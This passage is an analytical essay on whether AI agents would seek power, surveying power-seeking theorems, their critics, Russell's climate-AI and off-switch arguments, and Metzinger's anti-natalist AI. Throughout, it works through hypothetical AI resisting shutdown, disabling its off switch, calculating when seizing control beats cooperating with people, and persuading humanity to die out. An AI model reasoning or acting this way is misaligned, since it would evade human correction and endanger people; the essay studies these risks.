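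The agent will accept shutdown only if shutdown has the highest of the four numbers. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest, so the agent accepts shutdown one time in four and prefers to stay on three times in four. This is because an agent that stays on can pick whichever it likes best of paperclips, forest and pi, not because it has a special dislike of shutdown. If only one of those three were available, it would prefer to stay on just half the time. When staying on gives the agent *n* outcomes to choose from, the chance that it prefers to stay on is *n*/(*n* + 1).

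The result depends on drawing the utilities symmetrically, and developers do not choose goals that way. Suppose they train agents to accept shutdown, and 80% come to rank it above everything else while the other 20% still have random utilities. With three alternatives to shutdown, the share of agents that prefer to stay on falls from 75% to 0.2 × 0.75 = 15%.

| Outcomes available after staying on | Prefer to stay on, symmetric draw | Prefer to stay on, training works for 80% |
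|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 15% |
| 9 | 90% | 18% |
| 99 | 99% | 19.8% |

Extra options make it nearly certain that an agent will want to stay on under a symmetric draw, but they make little difference under this kind of training, because the agents it changes prefer shutdown however many alternatives they have. A 15% failure rate would still be alarming in a superintelligence, but that figure comes from the training's invented success rate, not from any fact about power.

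The example also makes staying on free. Suppose instead that the utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that resisting shutdown costs the agent an amount *c* on the same scale. The chance that resisting is worthwhile is then

3/4 − *c* + *c*⁴/4

An agent that prefers more options in 75% of cases does so in about 50% if getting them carries a penalty of 0.25, and in about 27% if the penalty is 0.5. So an agent can usually prefer more options but seldom find them worth fighting for.

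### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents in a Markov decision process, a simplified world where an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on which state it is in.

In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a junction. It can go right into a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. It can go left into a similar room, where it can stay in only one of the two states. Or it can enter a state it can never leave, which represents shutdown.

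Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there onwards, across the reward functions it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the best possible policy would collect from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and a state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

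The theorem concerns "most" reward functions, in an unusual sense. Any reward function, such as one that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, can be turned into a group of functions by reassigning its rewards to the states in every possible way. Turner and colleagues compare two sets of options, where the larger contains a copy of the smaller under different labels. They prove that at least as many functions in the group favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

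They also show that, when an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, avoiding shutdown is best under most reward functions if the agent has other states to settle in. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, avoiding capture by a ghost is usually best, even though most possible reward functions are unrelated to the game's score. The same tendency can make an agent careful. A robot in a room with a vase will usually do better not to smash it at once, because smashing it would leave the robot fewer options.

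The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that it can see the whole state of its world and that the world has the right symmetries. It also counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

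Other researchers have varied the assumptions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modelled an agent that moves resources between regions of its world. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Clark also describes a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent that has learned some goal compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This argument does not require the agent to act optimally, but it relies on an assumption about which goals training leaves open, which supporters and critics of counting arguments also dispute.

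### Objections to the theorem

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to using this theorem as evidence that AI will disempower humanity.

He points out that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control over humanity. The theorem may help explain why an agent that already wanted to dominate people would resist anyone who tried to stop it, but it does not explain why the agent would want to dominate them. Power in Turner's sense could equally help an agent benefit humanity or "save the whales".

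In his next objection, engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep in various ways but from which it can never return. In the branch example, they might offer 97 ways of counting sheep against the three outcomes of staying on. A symmetric draw would then send the agent to Dreamland 97% of the time, so the engineers could solve the problem just by adding more ways to count sheep. If that sounds absurd, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would treat all 97 as more or less the same. But then the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and we can infer little from the model's use of a single state for shutdown.

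Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever it would do if someone shuffled them. He imagines assigning a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling the numbers favour a crime, but this hardly makes him more likely to commit one. In the table, too, extra options have little effect on agents trained to accept shutdown.

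The comparison with a well-brought-up human assumes that training can give AI systems similarly reliable values. Thorstad supports this partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That answer is weak evidence about motives, as a good score on a moral quiz would be. Finding out what AI agents do when somebody is about to shut them down requires experiments. Thorstad's objections still show that the theorem cannot replace evidence about training.

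### Is power worth what it costs?

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help an agent achieve its goals, many agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that this does not follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as quickly as possible has no reason to take over the dairy industry first. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

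Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. This result does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because instrumental goals help with later choices, and Sia has none in this case.

Gallow's cases with several stages are more informative, and he finds some convergence in them. In one, a different prize is available each day, and taking a prize ends the game. Sia will almost certainly pass up the first prize, because she would take it only if it were better than every later one. She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose Sia would certainly choose prize *a* if her desires changed, but could choose either *a* or *b* if they didn't. If she may also care about whether her desires change, there are three possible results,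 and she keeps her desires in two of them. The reasoning from the branch example then gives a two-in-three chance that she keeps them. If the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve, she is also somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.

Gallow doubts that these biases make Sia dangerous. A world without people might offer her fewer choices, since agents keep forcing decisions on one another. Trying to exterminate humanity could leave much to chance, because the result would depend on how people responded. A preference for more choices need not even favour survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she lives. If her desires are random and other things are equal, she will probably play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing.

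Even when instrumental reasoning makes an act more likely, the act may still be unlikely. Similarly, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

Clark replies that a goal which takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, whatever other goals it might have had. If the agent is shut down before it finishes, less of the job gets done. This is correct, and it does not depend on drawing goals at random. But as Clark concedes, it shows only the direction of the incentive, not its strength.

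### When more power is predictably attractive

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's claim with fewer assumptions than Turner and colleagues made. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has a random utility function. Random here means that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He measures power by the lotteries the agent can bring about. A lottery assigns each possible outcome a probability, such as a 70% chance of forest and a 30% chance of paperclips.

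If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept at least some small risk to get it. Money or computing power might have this effect if it made the agent more likely to succeed at whatever it tried. Tarsney also considers pairs of positions that offer different lotteries, where one has a wider range than the other once we relabel the outcomes. He proves that the random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the wider range, and more likely if the other position's relabelled set lies inside that range without touching its edges.

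Tarsney thinks survival often gives an agent more power in the simplest sense. A destroyed agent can't act, while a surviving agent can choose whether to act, so survival usually offers everything that destruction does and more. In the branch example, however, staying on rules out the shutdown outcome, so a quarter of the agents choose shutdown. If they could still bring about exactly the same outcome later, staying on would never be worse.

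Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that one cannot always say which option offers more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two abilities. It can eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. Or it can boost one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The better ability depends on what kind of agent it is:

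| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants protection against it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the best possible chance of getting it. No measure of power could rank these two abilities in a way that correctly predicts every random agent's choice, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

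The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With such power, both agents in the table would get a utility of 1, the highest possible. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, and Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it.

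Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about the systems that people would find hardest to stop. It predicts much less about an agent with many rivals, because even the strongest agent there cannot hope for near-absolute power, and seeking it means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

### From a reason to seek power to actual harm

Tarsney does not claim to have shown that AI will harm people. An agent that has a reason to seek power will harm them only if several further things are true:

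1. Its makers have not given it goals that make it use power safely or leave power alone.
2. Gaining the power it wants means taking power or resources from people.
3. Harming people serves its goal better than trading with them, persuading them or obeying them.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.
5. It is able to succeed, or at least to do serious damage in the attempt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods, because it would very likely have the wrong goals. This is a claim about the goals that training produces as well as about power, so instrumental convergence alone cannot establish it.

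One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can get its preferred outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. That would probably be true of a paperclip maker and the people living on the iron ore it wants to use.

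Whether the agent would then harm people depends on how much it cares about them compared with what it could gain. Thorstad observes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone seeks control of the world, partly because people also value fairness and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may care at least somewhat about the people who live in them.

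Suppose a machine expects to make 6 million paperclips by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize control, it has a 70% chance of making 10 million and a 30% chance of making none. The attempt yields 7 million on average, so a machine that cares only about paperclips will try it. If the machine counts the harm to people as equal to losing 2 million paperclips, and the harm occurs only when it succeeds, the attempt is worth 0.7 × (10 − 2) = 5.6 million. That is less than the 6 million it expects from cooperating, so it will cooperate.

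But if controlling the Earth would let the agent mine other planets and make 10 billion paperclips, the attempt is worth about 7 billion paperclips, and the same concern for people makes almost no difference. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and doubts that developers will build agents with it. Bostrom's account of expanding into space with few resources explains how the potential gain could become so large. A modest concern for people could restrain an agent with a limited goal, such as supplying one factory, but an agent with an unlimited goal would have to value people enough to turn down a gain of any size.

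## When would the goal of protecting nature call for removing people?

A limited goal can be dangerous too. In a BBC Radio 4 interview, Stuart Russell imagined a very intelligent system told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration, a target it could reach and many people would support. According to Wells in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, Russell's imagined system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If its designers forbid it to kill anyone, it may persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left.

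In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the fault to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where only winning matters. Elsewhere, people care about more things than anyone could list, and the machine gives no weight to whatever its designers left out.

Suppose the climate system controls 100 plots of land and can use each one either to grow food or to capture carbon. Because its objective counts only carbon, it uses all 100 for capture. If its designers notice the resulting famine and reserve 30 plots for food, it will use the other 70 for capture, and may then divert the river that waters the 30. Each new rule protects only what it mentions, just as the rule against killing protected everyone alive but not the children they might have had.

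The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal, yet not understand the problems it was causing people. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that the program might understand those problems perfectly well, but its objective would not take them into account. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions the inventor Danny Hillis's comparison between uncontrollable AI systems and fossil-fuel corporations, which maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future even though their managers can read climate reports.

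### Would the climate system's plan work?

Russell meant the example as an illustration, but working through the arithmetic shows when people would be an obstacle to the system's goal.

The concentration of carbon dioxide will reach about 427.7 parts per million (ppm) in 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), compared with about 280 ppm before industry. Figures in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* imply that each part per million corresponds to roughly 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas. To reach its target, the system has to get rid of

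(427.7 − 280) × 7.8 ≈ 1,150 billion tonnes.

People will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. About half of each year's emissions stays in the air, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), so people are adding about 2.8 ppm a year. If everybody died tomorrow, that rise would stop, but the extra 148 ppm would still be there. The climate scientist David Keith said in a University of Chicago interview that ending emissions would stop the problem getting worse but wouldn't make it better.

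Oceans and land would go on absorbing some of the excess carbon dioxide, but the ocean would take in less as the air and water came into balance. Clearing the excess would therefore take longer than the 53 years needed at today's rate of about 22 billion tonnes a year. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that 15–40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for more than 1,000 years, depending on how much they emit.

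The plan would help the system most by letting forest grow back on abandoned farms. Karl-Heinz Erb and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the world's plants would hold about 916 billion tonnes of carbon if people did not use the land, roughly twice what they hold now. Growing that much extra plant matter would take in about 1,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is more than the excess. However, forests can take centuries to reach that size. The ocean would also release some of its carbon dioxide as the concentration in the air fell, so the system might still miss its target.

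Persuading people to have fewer children would take longer still. If nobody had another child and emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 80 years, people would emit another 43.3 × 80 ÷ 2 ≈ 1,730 billion tonnes. If half of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by a further 111 ppm. The real rise would be smaller, because oceans and land absorb a larger share when emissions are falling, but the concentration would still move away from the system's target for decades.

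To act quickly, a system would therefore have to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The Centre for Climate Repair's *Climate Repair at COP30* cites the scientist Johan Rockström's view that people need to remove 10 billion tonnes a year just to limit global warming. The table shows how long the system would take at that rate and at higher ones. The times are rough because they leave out any carbon dioxide that oceans and land absorb or release.

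| Removal per year (billion tonnes) | Years needed if emissions continue | Years needed if emissions stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | never gets there | 115 |
| 50 | 172 | 23 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Human emissions are a major obstacle only for a system with a low removal rate. A system that removes 10 billion tonnes a year cannot succeed until emissions stop, but it probably needs people to build and power its equipment. A system that removes 500 billion tonnes a year would finish only about eleven weeks sooner if emissions stopped.

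Emissions can also stop without anybody disappearing, if people replace coal, oil and gas and stop clearing forests. The climate restoration movement already wants almost the same result as Russell's system. *Climate restoration* on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the movement's aim as bringing carbon dioxide below 300 ppm by 2050 so that both humanity and nature can flourish. Even if all emissions stopped at once, reaching that target would require removing about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as people now emit.

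People might still be obstacles for other reasons. They might decide that 350 ppm was low enough and switch the system off, or want the land and electricity it was using. The system would then have the same kind of reason to resist them as the steelworks planner has to resist its owners. If it lost utility for every day above 280 ppm, even saving eleven weeks would be worthwhile, because human lives would carry no weight against it. Killing eight billion people would probably take longer than that and put the whole project at risk. That gives the system a reason to leave people alone, but nobody should want to depend on it.

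### Four ways to measure nature

Carbon dioxide concentration is a poor measure of nature, since a lifeless planet could also have 280 ppm. Someone who wanted a machine to protect nature might instead tell it to maximise the number of species, the total mass of wild living things, or the integrity of ecosystems, meaning roughly how fully each one retains the species and processes that belong there.

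| Objective | Reason to remove people | Reason to keep people | Unwelcome way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide at 280 ppm | They emit it, and they farm land where forest could grow | They can build and run removal equipment | Cover the countryside with capture machines |
| Number of species | Their farming, fishing and hunting cause extinctions | They breed rare animals and control introduced predators | Keep a few of each species in tanks and breed new kinds of beetle |
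| Wild biomass | Farmland holds much less plant matter than forest | They can plant trees and fight fires | Grow dense forest over every savannah |
| Ecosystem integrity | They count as damage if the standard is a world without them | They remove introduced species, and some ecosystems developed with people in them | Choose a standard that is easy to meet |

A machine that maximised wild biomass would mostly grow trees. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion tonnes, humans 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. By this measure, a 0.002% increase in plants would make up for the loss of every wild mammal. Removing human bodies would also make little difference to the total, but freeing farmland would make a large one. If people could get their food from a tenth of the land they now farm,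 the machine would get most of the benefit of removing them without doing so.

Under the species count, people have some value of their own, but all of them together add only one point. A machine with this objective would have a reason to keep *Homo sapiens* in existence, but a few thousand people in a reserve would be enough. It would have a reason to keep more for as long as it needed their help. For example, people have cleared introduced rats from hundreds of islands where the rats were eating seabirds' eggs and chicks. If people vanished, rats on the remaining islands would continue to prey on seabirds.

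A machine built to maximise integrity could treat people as part of an ecosystem or as damage to it, depending on which past or imagined ecosystem its designers choose as the standard. If they choose a world that humans never reached, every village lowers the score. But people in Australia managed the land with fire for tens of thousands of years, so removing them would create a new ecosystem rather than restore an old one. Ecologists can't settle which standard to use by measuring more carefully.

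The answer depends on the machine's abilities as well as its objective. Apart from that single point for *Homo sapiens*, and any standard of integrity that includes people, the machine's only reason to keep people is that they help it protect nature. A machine that could breed oryx and trap rats by itself would not need that help. It could also more easily reduce the damage people do, by supplying them with clean power and with food that needs little land. Whether it helped people or removed them would depend on which took fewer resources, unless its designers had also given it some concern for people.

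### Does ecocentric ethics ask for fewer people?

Perhaps a serious concern for nature requires leaving people out. Ecocentrism holds that ecosystems and species have value apart from their use to humans, and critics have long accused it of misanthropy.

Much of the argument goes back to *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), in which the American forester Aldo Leopold wrote that a thing is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends otherwise. By the biotic community he meant soils, waters, plants and animals together. Taken alone, the sentence is the kind of objective that Russell warns about, but Leopold was adding to the ethics his readers already had. In the same essay he described a human being as a "plain member and citizen" of the community, and asked for respect for its other members as well as for the whole.

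The philosopher J. Baird Callicott took Leopold's sentence almost literally. His 1980 essay *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* made the good of the biotic community the measure of its members' worth, so that a rare animal matters more than a common one. Callicott called a human population of over four billion a disaster for that community. Since humans, like bears, are omnivores, he suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for differences in size, which would probably mean a few million people. He did not propose killing anyone, but he treated misanthropy among environmentalists as a measure of how biocentric they were.

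Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called this kind of view "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that if the good of the whole decides what is right, it would not be wrong to kill one of several billion human beings to save a rare wildflower that contributes more to the biotic community than that person does.

Callicott later changed his position, arguing from the late 1980s that the land ethic adds to older duties without replacing them. People belong to families, countries and humanity as well as to the biotic community, and each membership brings its own duties. In 1999 he proposed two rules for conflicts between these duties. Duties to closer and older communities come first, but a duty that protects a stronger interest can override one that protects a weaker interest. The first rule forbids killing a person to save a flower. Under the second,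 the survival of an ancient forest can outweigh a logger's job but not the logger's life.

This answers Regan as far as humans are concerned, but it may not help with machines. Callicott's first rule protects people from one another because they have close ties. A machine has no human family, and if it followed the rule without such ties, it might put people on the same level as deer. Its makers would have to give it a special concern for humans separately.

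Paul Taylor avoided the problem in another way, by valuing individual organisms. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that every living thing has the same inherent worth. He thought that most other living things would benefit if humans died out, and imagined them saying "Good riddance!" But under his theory, causing human extinction would be wrong, because humans have as much worth as other organisms and may defend themselves, and the first duty towards any organism is not to harm it.

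Arne Naess, the Norwegian philosopher who founded the deep ecology movement, wanted fewer people. In their 1984 platform for the movement, he and George Sessions wrote that non-human life needs a substantially smaller human population to flourish, and that human life and culture could flourish with one too. Naess once suggested there should be no more than 100 million people, about one for every 80 alive today. But the platform begins with the principle that human and non-human life both have value in themselves, and Naess expected the decrease to be gradual.

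Les Knight's Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants the human population to fall to zero. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it rejects both killing and compulsion. The saboteur Musk imagined would share the movement's aim but pursue it without people's consent.

Russell's system seems to meet Knight's condition when it persuades people to have fewer children, but that depends on how it persuades them. Someone who reads Knight's arguments can compare them with other people's and reject them. A machine far better than humans at persuasion could tell each person whatever would convince them, so their agreement would be poor evidence of consent.

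Valuing ecosystems for their own sake does not by itself justify eliminating people. To reach that conclusion, one would also have to believe that individuals matter only for what they contribute to the whole, and that the right act is whichever produces the most value, regardless of anyone's rights. One would further have to believe that people will keep doing serious damage whatever anyone teaches them or pays them to do, and that removing them would harm the rest of nature less than any alternative.

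Callicott's 1980 essay comes close to claiming that individuals matter only for what they contribute, but Leopold, Taylor, Naess and the later Callicott all reject that claim. Knight may be as pessimistic as anyone about human behaviour, but he insists on consent, so he does not accept every means to a better result. The recovery of the sei whale after most countries stopped hunting it is also some evidence against this pessimism.

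An engineer who gave a machine Leopold's sentence as its only objective would unintentionally build in the two ethical premises. If a machine maximises one quantity, everything else matters to it only as a means, and no one's rights limit what it does. Leopold did not need to mention human rights because his readers already believed in them.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

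1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Under these principles, the machine treats an instruction as incomplete evidence of what people want. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes Russell's example of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A well-designed robot would have checked whether he meant his food and relatives too. A climate AI of this kind could infer from people building hospitals and sea walls that they wanted to be alive when carbon dioxide reached 280 ppm.

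The design would protect nature only as far as people wanted it protected. If most people came to prefer cheap timber to old forest, the machine would help them cut the forest down. An ecocentrist could object that forests deserve protection whatever people prefer.

The remedy's main attraction is that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) demonstrates this with a simple model, and Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel and says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average.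 Otherwise she says no, and the result is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

which is better than booking without asking. Letting Alice switch Rob off works in the same way, because she would do so only if the plan was bad for her. The general result is that a machine never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does better on average if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad for them.

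The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth only 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might also mishear the answer. If the chance of a mistake either way is *e*, and Rob does whatever it thinks Alice said, asking is worth

(1 − *e*) × 40.5 + *e* × (−0.5) = 40.5 − 41*e*.

Once *e* is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by not asking. When Rob was less sure what Alice wanted, asking was still worthwhile if she made mistakes up to about 31% of the time. With the 1.2% threshold, a climate system that expected people to give the wrong answer one time in fifty would go ahead without consulting them.

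A machine may also know things that people do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that such a machine can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, an engineer who saw a fire alarm at a carbon-capture plant would sensibly shut the plant down, but the machine might have a sensor showing no fire.

It is also unclear how to build this kind of uncertainty into existing systems. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that popular kinds of reinforcement learning produce agents with no internal representation of their objective, so they cannot be uncertain about it. Neth adds that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules these proofs assume.

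Russell lists other unsolved problems. People's preferences conflict, and their actions do not always reveal what they want. A machine might conclude from a losing chess move that the player wanted to lose. Preferences also change, so a machine might find it easier to change what people want than to give them what they want now. The problem in the second half of his climate example would then return, because a system that had persuaded everyone to prefer childlessness would be satisfying human preferences while humanity died out.

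The main objection is that the remedy may fail when the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that makes it count a harm as a benefit. There is also a 50% chance that people's preferences make its plan a disaster. Both happen 5% of the time. People then lose 50 points from the plan, while the machine calculates that they gain 54. They tell it to shut down, but it carries on because nothing it could learn about their preferences would make the plan look bad. Averaged over all cases, this failure loses people 2.5 points. Since they can never gain more than 2 points from the machine, they would be better off without it.

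An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but a machine with the wrong model of human preferences may have no reason to obey it. Carey shows that people can expect to benefit from the machine again if engineers program it to obey every shutdown command, regardless of what it calculates. But the faulty machine may still avoid situations in which people could give that command, if it can find a way. In one version of the example, it does this for a trivial reward.

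## Would a morally better agent want humanity to continue?

Carey's faulty machine harms people because it is wrong about what they value. A machine with better moral judgement than its makers might not be safer. Even if intelligence brings moral insight, and a superintelligence discovers what is right and does it, people would be safe only if doing what is right included keeping them alive. Several moral theories that philosophers take seriously do not guarantee that.

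A utilitarian machine would try to maximize pleasure among all beings that can feel. It would want people to be happy, but as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out, it might also decide that humans use too much space and energy for the pleasure they get, and replace them with digital minds. A Kantian machine could not kill people or lie to them, because it would have to treat every reasoning being as an end, but it would not have to care whether they lived well in a world built for machines. John Rawls proposed that a just society is one people would choose without knowing what place they would have in it. Such a society would protect its worst-off members, but a machine might leave humans out of the agreement, as humans leave out cows.

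*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the Kantian case. It suggests that if reason and morality go together, "supermoral" machines would be benevolent and want to protect human interests. A ban on killing is more reassuring than any protection the utilitarian machine offers.

Häggström points to a more extreme utilitarian case in Bostrom's work. Human brains produce far less pleasure than "hedonium", Bostrom's term for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram and second, so a machine that maximised pleasure would have a moral reason to turn them into hedonium. Bostrom suggests a compromise for designers who can choose the machine's values, which is to convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals. With about a hundred billion other galaxies available, this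 would reduce the total pleasure by roughly a hundred-billionth, but a strict maximiser would not accept even that loss.

### A kind machine that wants no more births

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a machine that turns against human existence out of compassion. Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, at least for humans, and that people should therefore stop having children. His machine reaches it in six steps:

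1. People build a superintelligence that is better than they are at moral reasoning, and they recognise this. It is altruistic and respects the values they gave it, including happiness for every creature that can feel.
2. It studies those creatures and finds far more suffering and frustration in their lives than they notice themselves. Hardly any of them achieve even a neutral balance.
3. It finds that suffering is more than the reverse of joy, because it brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control. People already sense this when they think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
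4. It infers that reducing suffering ranks above creating happiness in people's own values, although they had not realised it.
5. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
6. It knows that people cannot accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on living. It decides to act benevolently.

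Metzinger doesn't say exactly what the machine would do next, but he imagines it gently trying to persuade people that humanity should end. Anti-natalists generally oppose killing. If the machine persuaded everyone to stop having children, people alive today could live out their lives, and humanity would disappear in about 120 years. Metzinger expects people to declare war on the machine instead.

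He says the scenario is not a prediction and gives it no probability. He also allows that the claim about suffering in the second step "might be false", or that people might make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to their brains. The machine might help them do so, which he calls Scenario 2.

The scenario does not depend on moral realism either. Metzinger thinks moral sentences are neither true nor false, and his machine only works out what follows from values people already have. Petersen hoped that a similar search for coherence would make a machine ethical. In Metzinger's scenario the search ends with no more people, so rejecting moral realism does not rule out this kind of danger.

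Metzinger's machine would not favor preserving wild nature. He writes that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha".

### Which premise matters most?

Suppose a life contains 60 units of joy and 40 of suffering. If both count equally, the balance is 60 − 40 = 20. If suffering counts twice as much, the balance is 60 − (2 × 40) = −20. The machine could therefore reach its conclusion even if most lives contained more joy than suffering. If most lives contained more suffering than joy, it would not need to give suffering extra weight. A critic would have to refute both the claim that suffering counts more than joy and the claim that most lives contain more suffering than joy.

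Some philosophers object to the fifth step, arguing that non-existence cannot be better for someone who never exists. But the machine could reply that a world with less suffering is better even if it is not better for anyone in particular, and its plan would stay the same.

Both calculations count only feelings. Lukas Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, objects that this leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A woman with 40 units of joy and 60 of suffering might still be glad to have lived, because she brought up two children and finished a book. Metzinger's machine would attribute her gladness to existence bias. His argument depends most on this premise, because if the machine had to accept people's considered judgements of their own lives, it could not conclude that nearly all of them would be better off never having existed.

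Gloor argues that whether a machine treats the wish to live as a bias depends on what its makers mean by "ethics". If it learns people's values from their choices, it will never find such a bias, because people overwhelmingly choose to live. If it works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it can resolve their inconsistencies in many ways, and someone has to decide which to use. The makers' decisions would therefore settle much of the answer before the machine began studying people.

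This reply is strong because Gloor is sympathetic to Metzinger's concerns. He thinks the idea of existence bias has merit and that reducing suffering may well matter more than creating happiness. However, his reply does not show that the scenario is impossible, because designers could unknowingly choose a method that led to anti-natalism.

They could instead forbid the machine from ever treating the wish for humanity to survive as a mistake. Gloor recognises that this has a drawback, since people have had serious moral blind spots before and may want a machine to point out new ones. He favours a project with the broadest possible support, little suffering and safeguards against catastrophic failure. Requiring broad support would probably rule out universal anti-natalism but could allow Scenario 2.

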